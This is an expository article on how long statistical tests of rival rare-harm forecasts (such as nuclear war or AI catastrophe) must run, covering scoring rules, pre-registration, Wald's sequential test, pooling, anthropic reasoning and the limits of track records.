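# How long forecasting tests of rare harms must run, and how precursors can shorten them

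## Rare harms, annual probabilities and rival forecasts

A forecasting test compares probabilities stated in advance with what then happened. Meteorologists can run one in a season because they forecast rain and see the outcome every day. Nobody can test forecasts of nuclear war, or of a catastrophe caused by an AI system, that quickly, because the event may not happen even once in a lifetime.

Suppose model A gives such a harm a 1% chance of occurring in any given year and model B gives it 0.1%. A government that believed A might reasonably spend ten times as much on prevention as one that believed B. Yet the chance of a decade without the harm is about 90% under A and 99% under B. Such a decade is likely under either model, so observing one does very little to show which is right.

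The 1% and the 0.1% are annual base rates. A harm's annual base rate is the probability that it occurs at least once in a given year. A and B are rival models, which means they give the same event different probabilities. "Model" here means any account of the world that gives an event a probability, such as a computer simulation, a theory that includes a probability estimate, or one expert's considered guess.

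### From one year to a century

The United States government has used a 1% annual probability since the 1960s, when it based its flood insurance programme on the level that floodwater has a 1-in-100 chance of reaching in any year. People call a flood that reaches this level the hundred-year flood, because such floods come 100 years apart on average. The name sounds as if one such flood will come every century, and it often confuses people, as Holmes and Dinicola (2010) note in *100-Year flood*.

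The arithmetic is different. The chance of getting through one year without the flood is 0.99. If every year carries the same chance, independently of the others, the chance of getting through *n* years is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. For an annual probability *p*, the chance of at least one event in *n* years is therefore

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 100, this comes to about 63%. Over a century, the chance of no such flood is 37%, of exactly one 37%, and of two or more 26%. Model B's 0.1% a year becomes 9.5% over a century. The tenfold gap between the models narrows to less than sevenfold because A's probability grows more slowly as it approaches 100%.

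Statisticians usually write this with a rate λ in place of the yearly probability. The Poisson assumption is that events occur independently at a constant average rate, so the chance of none in *t* years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. For rare events, the rate and the yearly probability are close enough to be interchangeable. Model A's yearly probability of 0.01, for example, corresponds to a λ of 0.01005 a year.

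Forecasters often give only a long-horizon number, so the formula must be reversed to find the annual probability. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) does this with forecasts of genetically engineered pandemics from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest on global catastrophes. The calculation treats the rate as constant over the seven years from 2023 to 2030. Because the rate may have changed by then, it calculates the later rate separately, using the fact that the chance of no pandemic by 2050 is the chance of none by 2030 times the chance of none between 2030 and 2050. With invented forecasts of 2% by 2030 and 10% by 2050, the implied risk is 0.29% a year until 2030 and 0.42% a year from 2030 to 2050. Someone who gave those two forecasts would be predicting a rising rate, perhaps without realizing it.

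A constant rate is an assumption about the world, but people tend to apply it mistakenly to their own uncertainty as well. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this mistake. Someone who puts the chance of nuclear war at 5% a year will presumably lower that figure if forty years pass without one. If the 5% stays fixed, the chance of a nuclear war within a century is 99.4%. If the forecaster lowers it as quiet years pass, the chance is 83%. The post uses 5% to make the difference easy to see. With more realistic inputs, the chance is 76% with a fixed rate and 57% with one that is revised over time.

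The same discrepancy arises with A and B. Someone who finds them equally plausible should put this year's chance of the harm at 0.55%. Applying the formula to 0.55% gives 42% over a century, while averaging the two models' century figures gives 36%. The 36% is correct, because each year without the harm makes B more likely to be true.

For some harms, a constant rate doesn't make sense even as an approximation. A commenter on the same post distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk lasts as long as some condition does. For example, the risk of nuclear war lasts while countries keep arsenals. A step risk comes from passing through a transition, and the commenter counts AI catastrophe as one. A model of a step risk can still be tested, but it needs a separate probability for each year or for each stage of the transition, instead of a flat 1%.

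When an expert calculates a tiny probability, the result is conditional on the calculation being sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable*, using risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider as their test case. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the reasoning behind model B contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the true risk is 2% a year. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 0.2% a year, twice B's estimate. B's proponents therefore need to decide before the test starts whether 0.1% is only the output of their argument or the number they would bet on, because the test will assess only the number they register.

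### Likelihood ratios and the two errors

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed record under one model divided by its probability under the other. If the harm occurs this year, the ratio is 0.01 divided by 0.001, which is 10 in favour of A. If it does not, the ratio is 0.999 divided by 0.99, or about 1.009 in favour of B. The ratios for separate years multiply, so ten years without the harm give a ratio of about 1.09 in favour of B. Multiplying prior odds by the ratio gives the updated odds, so someone who started at even odds should be about 52% confident in B after those ten years.

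A test that must choose between models A and B can wrongly choose either one. One crude rule is to watch for ten years, then choose A if the harm has occurred and B if it has not. This rule wrongly chooses A about 1% of the time when B is true, but wrongly chooses B about 90% of the time when A is true, so reporting only the 1% would be misleading. With B as the starting hypothesis, statisticians call wrongly choosing A a type I error and wrongly staying with B a type II error. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in 1933 that, for a given limit on type I errors, no test has fewer type II errors than one that uses the likelihood ratio. How long such a test must run depends on how low both error rates must be.

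### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper when forecasters get their best expected score by stating their true beliefs, and only by doing so. Some natural-looking rules fail this test. For example, if forecasters' scores equal the probability they gave to whatever happened, someone who believes a risk is 1% gets the best expected score by announcing zero.

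The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave the actual outcome. The Brier score is minus the sum of the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcome, so higher is better. Many forecasting sites drop the minus sign and count only one of the two outcomes, which halves the number. For a single year, the rival models score as follows.

| Score and outcome | Model A (1%) | Model B (0.1%) |
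|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, quiet year | −0.010 | −0.001 |
| Logarithmic, harm occurs | −4.605 | −6.908 |
| Brier, quiet year | −0.0002 | −0.000002 |
| Brier, harm occurs | −1.960 | −1.996 |

The Brier and logarithmic rules are both strictly proper, but they treat small probabilities very differently. When the harm occurs, the Brier penalties of A and B differ by less than 2%, even though A gave the harm ten times the probability that B did. Their logarithmic scores differ by 2.303, the natural logarithm of 10, because the difference between two logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens scores minus infinity, and later successes cannot offset that.

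Counting correct calls can't distinguish A from B. This zero-one score, which Gneiting and Raftery include among their examples, rewards a forecast only for the outcome it ranks as most likely. A and B both rank "no harm" first every year, so they always get the same score.

### Exposure

An annual probability depends on exposure, which may be changing. Exposure is the amount of opportunity for the event, counted in unit-years (one reactor or one company observed for one year), miles, runs or queries. If A's 1% held when 1,000 sites were running a dangerous process, and 2,000 sites run it now, the same hazard per site gives just under 2% a year. If a model gives only "1% a year", it is unclear whether that doubling counts for or against the model. Stating a rate per unit of exposure removes the ambiguity. It also allows a test to gather evidence from many units in the same year, provided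 that the units don't all fail together.

### What pre-registration fixes

Pre-registration means fixing the forecasts, and the rules for judging them, in public before anyone knows the outcome. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017) argue in *The Preregistration Revolution* that this is necessary because people who know how something turned out tend to believe they would have predicted it, and because a vague prediction lets many outcomes count as a success. In one of their examples, a biomedical researcher predicts that a treatment will improve health, looks at five outcomes, and afterwards identifies the only one that improved as the most relevant. A forecaster of rare harms has the same freedom with near misses. If a cyberattack shuts down a hospital network for a week and several patients die, A could decide afterwards whether that was the catastrophe to which A gave 1%.

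*The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, a reply to Nosek and colleagues, separates two safeguards that are both often called preregistration. Registering a prediction shows how the hypothesis arose, and registering an analysis plan shows how the evidence was produced. A test of A against B needs both probabilities registered, along with the exact calculation that will be used to decide between them after the years of observation.

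The event definition deserves the most care, because a single event can decide the result. On the logarithmic score, a year with the harm moves the comparison about 250 times as far as a year without it. Prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, show how often definitions fail. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) reports disputed outcomes in 1,634 of 529,408 markets, or 0.31%. The wording at launch only weakly predicted which markets would be disputed. Reviewing the 5% of contracts that seemed riskiest from their wording would have caught only 27.4% of the disputes.

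The 0.31% rate is about three times model B's annual probability of 0.1%. The comparison is loose, because the rate counts disputes per contract rather than errors per year. But if a test falsely recorded the harm in 0.31% of the years without it, a recorded event would have a probability of about 1.3% under A and 0.4% under B. The likelihood ratio favoring A would then fall from 10 to about 3.2.

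Two cases from 2026 show how this happens. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a market on Iran in which traders pushed the price to near zero because they agreed that an operation to rescue an F-15E did not meet the contract's terms, but the market resolved against them. In the other case, the company Strategy sold bitcoin in the last week of May and disclosed the sale on June 1, and a student bought contracts that were to pay if it sold any by May 31. According to Mint's *How a student’s surefire bet on Polymarket went to zero*, the Polymarket exchange then issued a note requiring news of the sale to be out by the night of May 31, and he lost $35,000. This problem with dates would be worse in an annual test of a rare harm, since investigators may need years to establish what caused a disaster. The registration has to specify whether the date of the event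 or the date of its discovery counts.

A checklist helps somewhat. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes instructions for an AI agent that rates draft questions from 0 to 100 for clarity. The agent checks whether key terms are defined, whether the date is unambiguous and whether the source that will settle the question could be read two ways. A question about whether someone will "endorse" something would probably fail these checks, while one settled by a reported number would pass.

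The registration should also name the resolver who will apply the definition. Polymarket sends disputes to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA. A Wall Street Journal analysis in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* found that in nearly one in five disputes over a year, at least one voter had a financial stake in the answer. The resolver should come from neither A's proponents nor B's, because both have their reputations at stake.

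The last element is the stopping rule, which determines when the test ends. Without one, A's proponents could end the test in their favor on the day of the first event, while B's could end it after a long stretch without events. Nosek and colleagues warn that letting the results influence whether to collect more data raises the chance of a misleading finding. A sequential test, which checks the evidence as it arrives, avoids this problem by stopping at a likelihood ratio fixed in advance.

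Writing all this down well is hard. Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, compared 53 registrations on a form with 26 detailed questions and 53 on a form with little guidance. The detailed form left researchers less room to improvise, though neither form removed all of it. Two coders reading the same registration agreed only 14% of the time on how many hypotheses it contained. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* cites a study of 16 psychology papers which found frequent departures from the registered plans. It also makes the more basic objection that registration cannot guarantee sound statistics, because researchers who strictly follow a faulty plan will still draw invalid conclusions. That seems right, and it is a reason to run the analysis on simulated records from A and from B before registering it.

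### Estimating, choosing and ranking

Arguments about rare harms often mix three tasks. One is estimating the annual probability of a harm, with a margin of error. One event in 50 years suggests a probability of about 2% a year, with a very wide margin. If there were no events in 50 years, the best-fitting rate is zero, which hardly anyone would believe, so the useful estimate is an upper limit.

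Choosing between A and B requires less information than estimating the true rate. The test needs only the probability that each model assigns to the record, and it can strongly favour one model while the true rate remains poorly known. The favoured model may still be wrong, so concluding that A beat B is a much weaker claim than concluding that the risk is 1% a year. If the true rate is 5% a year, the evidence will eventually favour A heavily, although A understates the risk fivefold. In the long run, the likelihood ratio drifts towards A whenever the true rate is above about 0.39% a year and towards B whenever it is below.

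Skill rankings compare forecasters, or their methods, over many questions. Gneiting and Raftery note that average scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same set of situations, since otherwise a forecaster can look good by answering easier questions. Even a fair ranking doesn't establish who is good at forecasting rare harms, because most questions in such a set have probabilities far from 1%, and someone who reliably tells 30% from 60% may not be able to tell 1% from 0.1%. Ambiguous questions also distort rankings. In the Iran market, one statistical method for detecting skilled traders classed those who had bet against the event as unskilled losers, although they had been responding to public information about a criterion that nobody had precisely defined.

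## How long a direct test must run

A direct test counts how often the harm itself occurs. The likelihood ratios already worked out for model A (1% a year) and model B (0.1% a year) are 10 in favour of A for a year with the harm and about 1.009 in favour of B for a year without it, so even the least demanding version of the test takes centuries.

### Waiting for silence to settle it

Suppose the harm never occurs. The ratio in favour of B grows by the same small factor each year, and the number of quiet years it needs to reach 20 to 1 is

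$$n=\frac{\ln 20}{\ln(0.999/0.99)}=\frac{2.996}{0.00905}\approx 331$$

Evidence that favours B by 20 to 1 makes someone who began at even odds about 95% confident in B, but it only brings someone who began at 20 to 1 in favour of A to even odds.

Even if B is right, there is only a 72% chance of getting those 331 quiet years. In the other 28% of cases, the harm occurs at least once, and each occurrence offsets the evidence from about 254 quiet years.

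The test would be only slightly shorter if B said that the harm was impossible. It would still take 298 years without the harm for the evidence to favor B over A by 20 to 1, because the strength of that evidence grows only in proportion to the number of events that A predicted for those years.

The rule of three gives a similar figure without any rival model. After *n* years with no events, the 95% upper limit on the annual probability is about 3/*n*. At that limit, *n* years without an event would have only a 5% chance. Solving $(1-p)^n=0.05$ gives *p* ≈ ln 20/*n*, and ln 20 is about 3. For example, no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the annual probability has been constant, those 81 years put its upper limit at about 3.7%, so it could still easily be 1% or 0.1%. Lowering the limit below 1% would take 299 years without an event, and lowering it below 0.1% would take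 almost 3,000.

### A test of fixed length

A registered test also needs a rule for what to conclude if the harm occurs. The simplest design fixes the number of years and the number of events that count as a win for A. Suppose both error rates must be at most 5%.

If the test chooses A after a single event, it must run 299 years before the chance of wrongly choosing B when A is true falls to 5%. But if B is true, there is a 26% chance of at least one event in 299 years, so the test would wrongly choose A far too often. Requiring two events lengthens the test to 473 years and lowers that error to 8%, which is still too high. Requiring three events lengthens it to 628 years and makes both errors low enough, with the test wrongly choosing A 2.6% of the time when B is true and wrongly choosing B just under 5% of the time when A is true.

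This design wastes time when the evidence comes early. If the harm occurred three times in the first 50 years, the result would already be certain, but the registered analysis would not be due for more than 500 years.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the sequential probability ratio test, which avoids this waste. The test ends when the likelihood ratio crosses either of two thresholds. For a 5% error rate on each side, Wald's approximate thresholds are 19 to 1 in favor of either A or B. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that this test needs the fewest observations on average of any test with the same error rates, whichever model is true.

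The average length is a distance divided by a speed. The distance is how far the logarithm of the likelihood ratio has to travel. Each threshold lies at ln 19, or 2.94, from the start. The test ends at the right threshold 95% of the time and at the wrong one 5% of the time, so the average distance towards the truth is 0.9 × 2.94, or 2.65. The speed is the average amount that one year adds:

- If B is true, 0.999 × 0.00905 − 0.001 × 2.303 = 0.00674 a year.
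- If A is true, 0.01 × 2.303 − 0.99 × 0.00905 = 0.01407 a year.

Dividing gives about 393 years if B is true and 188 if A is true. In general, for a higher annual probability *p*, a lower one *q* and an error rate ε on both sides, the expected lengths are

$$T_q\approx\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}{(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}-q\ln\frac{p}{q}},\qquad T_p\approx\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}{p\ln\frac{p}{q}-(1-p)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}}$$

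where $T_q$ applies if the lower probability is true and $T_p$ if the higher one is. The table gives all the durations so far, in years, for four pairs of models.

| Rival annual probabilities | Silence until 20 to 1 | Fixed length, 5% errors | Sequential, lower is true | Sequential, higher is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 1% | 31 | 61 | 37 | 18 |
| 1% and 0.1% | 331 | 628 | 393 | 188 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 595 | 3,140 | 1,710 | 1,360 |
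| 0.1% and 0.01% | 3,330 | 6,290 | 3,950 | 1,890 |

Dividing both probabilities by ten makes every test about ten times as long. Tests also take longer when the two models' probabilities are closer together. If B gave 0.5% instead of 0.1%, a sequential test would take about 1,400 to 1,700 years, and a fixed one would need at least 23 events to decide for A. The 595 quiet years in that row are misleading on their own, because at 0.5% a year the chance of going that long without an event is only about 5%.

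### When one event moves the ratio tenfold

Wald's thresholds and the length formula assume that the test ends exactly on a threshold, but the ratio usually jumps past it by some amount, called overshoot. In a test of A against B, overshoot hardly matters on B's side, because the ratio moves towards B by less than 1% a year. It is large on A's side, because each event multiplies the ratio by ten. One event isn't enough to reach the threshold of 19 to 1, and a second soon after the first takes the ratio to nearly 100 to 1.

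An exact calculation that includes the jumps gives average test lengths of about 415 years if B is true and 245 if A is true, compared with the formula's 393 and 188. The error rates also change, to about 2.3% for wrongly choosing A and slightly more than 5% for wrongly choosing B.

Lehmann (2012) gives a milder example in *Sequential Probability Ratio Tests*, with probabilities of 5% and 17% per trial and target error rates of 5% and 10%. The formula gives an average of about 30 trials if the lower probability is true and 25 if the higher one is. The exact averages are 31.4 and 30.0. A fixed-length test would need 57 trials, so the sequential test still needs just over half as many trials on average.

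The approximate thresholds guarantee that the two error rates add up to no more than the two targets combined, but not that each rate meets its own target, as Fischer and Ramdas (2024) explain in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*. Thresholds of 20 to 1 on each side do guarantee 5% for each error, however often the analyst looks at the data. If B is true, the ratio in favour of A is multiplied each year by 10 with probability 0.001 and by 0.991 with probability 0.999, so the average multiplier is 1. By Ville's inequality, a quantity that starts at 1, never goes below zero and has an average that stays at 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. A registered test of rare harms should probably use the 20 to 1 thresholds, since they only increase the number of quiet years B needs to win from 326 to 331.

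Fischer and Ramdas also recover some of the evidence wasted when the ratio overshoots the threshold. In a test that can stop only in favour of A, at 20 to 1, a harm in the first year raises the ratio to 10. A second in the next year would raise it to 100, when 20 is enough. Their method caps the ratio at 20 and uses the surplus to shrink the penalty for quiet years, keeping the ratio's average under B at 1. The penalty at first falls from 0.9% a year to 0.1%, so a second event can end the test in favour of A up to about 590 years after the first, instead of about 180. The error guarantee is the same, and the improved test never stops later than the original.

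Even with these refinements, the harm must occur at least twice for A to win at 5% error rates. If the harm is a catastrophe that governments are trying to prevent, A can win only after prevention has failed repeatedly.

### If neither model is right

The true probability may lie between those of A and B. If it is about 0.39% a year, the evidence on average favours neither model, and the sequential test ends only when chance pushes the evidence past a threshold. That takes about 530 years on average, longer than under either model, and which model the test then selects is close to random. Lehmann notes that the expected length typically peaks between the two probabilities, and this peak can exceed the length of the fixed test. For probabilities of 40% and 60% with error rates of 0.5%, the fixed test needs 160 trials, while the sequential test needs 170 on average if the true probability is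 50%.

Those who register a test can limit this problem by setting a maximum length and agreeing that nobody wins if the test reaches it without crossing a threshold. Tests of rare harms would usually end this way. B needs a record of at least 326 years to win at Wald's thresholds, so a test capped at 50 years could end only in a win for A or in no decision. If A is right, the chance of two or more events in 50 years is about 9%.

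### Counting in expected events

The durations in the table vary widely in years but are similar in expected events. Over the 331 years without an event that bring the ratio to 20 to 1, A predicts 3.3 events and B predicts 0.33. With probabilities of 0.1% and 0.01%, the wait is ten times as long, but the predicted numbers of events are the same. When the probabilities are small, the natural logarithm of the ratio after a period without events is the number of events A predicted minus the number B predicted. In both cases this difference is about 3, which is ln 20. A fixed-length test must run long enough for A to predict about 6.3 events.

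Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?*, found a similar dependence on the number of events in simulations of a different problem. They tested whether a measured feature was related to a rare event, in data where the feature was slightly higher on average when the event occurred. In one set of simulations, half of the observations were events, and the sample grew from 200 to 2,000. The power of the test, meaning its chance of detecting the relationship, quickly approached 100%. In the other set, the sample grew by the same amount but the number of events stayed at 100. The power levelled off well below 100%, because the extra observations were all non-events. They also showed that researchers could discard most of the non-events and lose almost no power.

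The parallel with A and B isn't exact, because quiet years do count in a test of two rates. They add to the number of events that each model predicts. But both results are reasons not to judge a dataset by its size. A file with a million uneventful records may contain less evidence than one with a thousand records and 20 events.

The same unit applies to estimating an unknown rate without two rival models to compare. In *Bayesian Posteriors For Arbitrarily Rare Events*, Fudenberg, He and Imhof (2016) consider an observer who starts with a spread of beliefs about an unknown probability and updates them as data come in. In one example, a physician must decide whether a new drug or a routine operation is less likely to cause a rare, life-threatening complication. They ask how much data the observer needs to estimate the probability with a small relative error, so mistaking 0.1% for 0.2% counts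 as a large error.

For a wide class of starting beliefs, an observer can learn an event's probability to the required accuracy if the expected number of events (the number of observations times the true probability) exceeds some constant. The constant depends on the starting beliefs and the accuracy required, but not on how rare the event is. In the best earlier result, the expected number of events required grew without limit as the event became rarer. Fudenberg and colleagues also show that their condition cannot be weakened. A harm that is ten times rarer therefore takes ten times as long to learn about, and no better way of updating beliefs can avoid this.

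Their result fails for observers who have almost ruled out tiny probabilities in advance. In the paper's example, the starting belief in a probability *p* is proportional to $e^{-1/p}$. Such an observer initially considers probabilities near 1% about $10^{391}$ times as plausible as those near 0.1%. The amount of data needed then grows with the square of the rarity, so a harm that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as long to test. People on either side of disputes about catastrophic risk may hold beliefs somewhat like this, and a test that would satisfy a neutral observer won't satisfy them.

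Estimating a rate precisely takes longer than choosing between two rates that are far apart. In *WARNING*, an essay on the limits of quantitative finance, Lo and Mueller (2010) calculate the standard error, or typical size of the error, of an estimated annual probability. With 100 years of data, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points for an event with a true probability of 2% a year. For a 1% event it is 1 point, as large as the probability itself. Reducing that to a quarter of the probability takes about 1,600 years, in which 16 events would be expected. These figures assume ideal data, and Lo and Mueller warn that correlation between years, measurement errors or a changing rate would make the estimates less precise.

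Lo and Mueller also point out that rare events aren't necessarily hard to predict. One type of total solar eclipse occurs only 49 times between 4000 BCE and 6000 CE, but astronomers can predict each one very accurately because they understand the mechanics. The test lengths of centuries in the table apply to models that give only a rate. A model could be seriously tested within a year if it put a 50% probability on the harm occurring next year and almost none on most other years, though few models of catastrophe are that specific.

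### Rates that rise, and models that part later

A constant rate is the least favourable case for a short test. Suppose instead that model A puts the rate of the harm at 0.3% a year today and says that it doubles every year, while B's rate stays negligible. Since silence counts against A in proportion to the events A predicts, we need the time at which A's predictions add up to 3:

$$\int_0^t 0.003\cdot 2^{s}\,ds=\frac{0.003\,(2^t-1)}{\ln 2}=\ln 20$$

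The solution is about 9.4 years. If the rate had stayed at 0.3%, the same evidence would have taken about 1,000 years. (The 0.3% has to be a rate here, not an annual probability, because a probability that kept doubling would pass 100% in the tenth year.)

Nearly all of this evidence comes at the end. After five quiet years, about halfway through, the ratio in favour of B is only 1.14, so the test has provided almost no evidence. The ratio is 3 after eight years and 9 after nine, and it reaches 20 before the middle of the tenth.

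The result also depends heavily on the doubling time. If the rate doubles every two years, it takes about 17 years without an event for the evidence against the model to reach 20 to 1. At 9.4 years, when the yearly-doubling model has lost, the two-year version still gives an 80% chance of no events. A's proponents could then say that they had the right idea and were only slightly wrong about the speed. They may be right, but that would be a new model, and its test would have to start with a new registration. If they are unsure about the doubling time at the outset, they can register a weighted average of several growth paths. The average will take longer to refute than the fastest path, but it leaves its proponents less room to change the doubling time afterwards.

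Some rival models give the same forecasts for years before they differ. Suppose models A and B both put the probability of the harm at 0.1% a year for the next two decades, after which A's forecast rises to 1% a year once some technology is in wide use. The likelihood ratio is exactly 1 in each of the first 20 years, so even a catastrophe in year 12 would be no evidence about which model is right. The 331 years of testing would therefore start in year 21.

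Years without the harm can't refute a warning about conditions that don't exist yet. An early event also doesn't support the warning if both sides considered it equally likely. A test's length should include only the years in which the registered probabilities differ, weighted by how much they differ.

### Many units at once

Watching many units at once shortens the wait without changing the number of expected events. Suppose A gives each chemical plant a 1% chance of an accident per year, and B gives it 0.1%. If accidents at different plants are independent, watching 100 of them for a year gives 100 plant-years of data. The 331 quiet years then become 3.3, and the fixed-length test takes just over six years instead of 628.

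The plants don't all have to be equally dangerous. If the models give each plant its own probability, the expected numbers of events can still be added together, with plants at higher risk contributing more. But the test needs a separate registered forecast for each plant or class of plant. If a model gives only an average, the result can be misleading when the safest plants happen to supply most of the data.

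Whether the plants fail independently matters much more. If the 100 plants are independent, A gives a year without any accident a 37% chance and B gives it 90%, so a quiet year favours B by about 2.5 to 1. If all 100 run the same control software and would fail together, A gives a quiet year a 99% chance and B gives it 99.9%, so the ratio is back to 1.009, the same as for a single plant. Real units are usually partly correlated, and the stronger the correlation, the fewer independent units they are equivalent to.

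Pooling also can't add evidence about a harm that happens to the whole world at once. If A gives a global catastrophe a 1% chance each year, A expects one per century, even if the world is divided into 100 regions. Pooling shortens the test only when each unit could suffer the harm separately. The test then measures the probability of the smaller harm, and a further argument has to connect it to the global one.

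### Harms that would end the test

Some harms, such as human extinction, would leave nobody alive to record the result. Each year without extinction can provide evidence for B, but nobody could ever record the outcome that would favor A. It is disputed whether the years without extinction still count as evidence in such a case.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that records of the past systematically understate the risk of such events. In their simplest model, a catastrophe had a probability *P* of occurring during some past period, and humanity had a probability *Q* of surviving it. Given that people exist today, the probability that the catastrophe occurred is

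$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

which is lower than *P* because many of the histories that included the catastrophe have nobody left in them. With *P* at 50% and *Q* at 10%, it comes to about 9%. Ćirković and colleagues divide the first figure by the second to get an "overconfidence parameter", here 5.5. As the chance of survival approaches zero, the parameter grows without limit. They conclude that historical records deserve no confidence at all as a guide to events that would certainly have wiped out humanity.

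Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this overlooks the evidence that people have survived so long. Survivors' records do tend to show fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest, but long survival is also more likely if the rate is low. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel in a simple model of repeated eruptions, so the observed frequency is a good guide to the true one if the record is long enough. If every eruption would be fatal and none has happened over many generations, the survivors should conclude that eruptions are very unlikely, just as someone who sees a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row should conclude that it rarely lands heads.

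Thomas gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. The researcher learns little from the fact that none of them died of a heart attack before reaching 100, because he would have found ten centenarians even if the diet were unhealthy. If he had chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all ten had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. People who register a test of A against B today are like those young people, because they exist when the test starts. The chance that they and their successors survive the next 331 years is 3.6% under A and 72% under B. If their successors are there to read the record, it favours B by 20 to 1, as it would for any other harm. The case for discounting the evidence is stronger for the distant past, where nobody chose the observers in advance, although Thomas rejects it there too.

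Even if Thomas is right, the error rates for such a harm do not hold among survivors alone. When A is true, the 5% limit on wrongly choosing B holds across all possible histories, including those in which the test ends because everyone is dead, but the test chooses B in every history where someone is left to announce the result.

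## Whether track records can reveal skill at small probabilities

Testing forecasts of a rare harm directly can take centuries, so when two forecasters disagree about a catastrophe, a government might instead believe the one with the better record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that this cannot work for human extinction caused by AI.

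Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways of justifying a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but there is no such record for extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with thousands of observed small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, backed by a track record. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that track records are very useful in geopolitics, but argue that good scores on ordinary questions reveal almost nothing about how someone handles tiny probabilities.

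Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another puts it at one in a million. The first may have the better overall record because of slightly better accuracy on everyday questions, yet overstate tiny risks by a factor of thousands. A government that trusted this forecaster might impose burdensome restrictions to address a negligible risk, and it could not have detected the error from the record.

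### Forecasters F and G

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment in which the true probabilities of many events are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Forecasters F and G both know every true probability. F reports them all exactly, and G does too, except that G reports 1% for any event whose true probability is lower than that. F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic (log) score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of the higher average score.

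A footnote gives the reasoning. Only 1% of the events have true probabilities below G's floor of 0.01. On those events, F's expected advantage in log score is roughly the size of the floor, so over all events it averages roughly 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The scores vary far more, with a variance of about 0.1 according to the footnote. The typical error in an average of *N* scores is therefore $\sqrt{0.1/N}$, which is well below 0.0001 only once *N* reaches about $1/0.01^4$, or a hundred million. F's advantage in Brier score is about 100 times smaller, so *N* must be about 10,000 times larger.

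### Scoring both on the same questions

The footnote's calculation depends on F and G forecasting different sets of events, so much of the variance comes from which events each happens to get. A forecaster who correctly gives an event 50% scores −0.69 whatever happens, while one who correctly gives an event 99% usually scores −0.01. Paired scoring removes this source of variance by giving both forecasters the same questions and using only the difference between their scores.

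If F and G answer the same questions, they give identical forecasts on 99% of them, so those questions add no noise to the comparison. The approximation that follows is original to this reference, not taken from the essay.

Take a question with a true probability of 0.2%. If the event does not happen, F gains 0.008 on G. If it does, F loses ln 5, or 1.61. F's expected gain is 0.998 × 0.008 − 0.002 × 1.61, or about 0.0048. For true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and a floor ε, the average gain and its variance are approximately

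$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_0^\varepsilon\left(p\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon}+\varepsilon-p\right)dp=\frac{\varepsilon}{4},\qquad \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_0^\varepsilon p\left(\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon}\right)^2dp=\frac{\varepsilon}{4}$$

With ε at 1%, both are 0.0025. On a bell curve, F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected total gain is 1.645 standard deviations above zero. The number of questions below 1% must therefore be

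$$n\approx\frac{1.645^2\times 0.0025}{0.0025^2}\approx 1{,}080$$

Only one ordinary question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, so F and G would have to answer about 108,000 ordinary questions to get 1,080 useful ones. The same calculation with the Brier score gives slightly lower numbers, because the differences in score, though smaller, also vary less.

| Questions that F and G answer | Log score | Brier score |
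|---|---|---|
| Separate sets, as in the essay | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| The same questions, with all probabilities | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| The same questions, all below 1% | 1,080 | 810 |

The organiser of such a test could find the useful questions without knowing the true probabilities, by picking those to which G assigns exactly 1%. Discarding the rest loses no evidence about which forecaster is better.

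We would expect about 5.4 of the 1,080 events to happen. With so few, the bell curve approximation is slightly off, and F's chance of being ahead is closer to 93%. Raising it to 95% takes about 1,400 questions. A statistically significant lead requires more than being ahead, and an 80% chance of one takes roughly 2,500 questions by the same approximation.

The expected number of events doesn't depend on where G's floor is. If G never went below 0.01%, the comparison would take about 108,000 questions with true probabilities below 0.01%, and the expected number would still be about 5.4.

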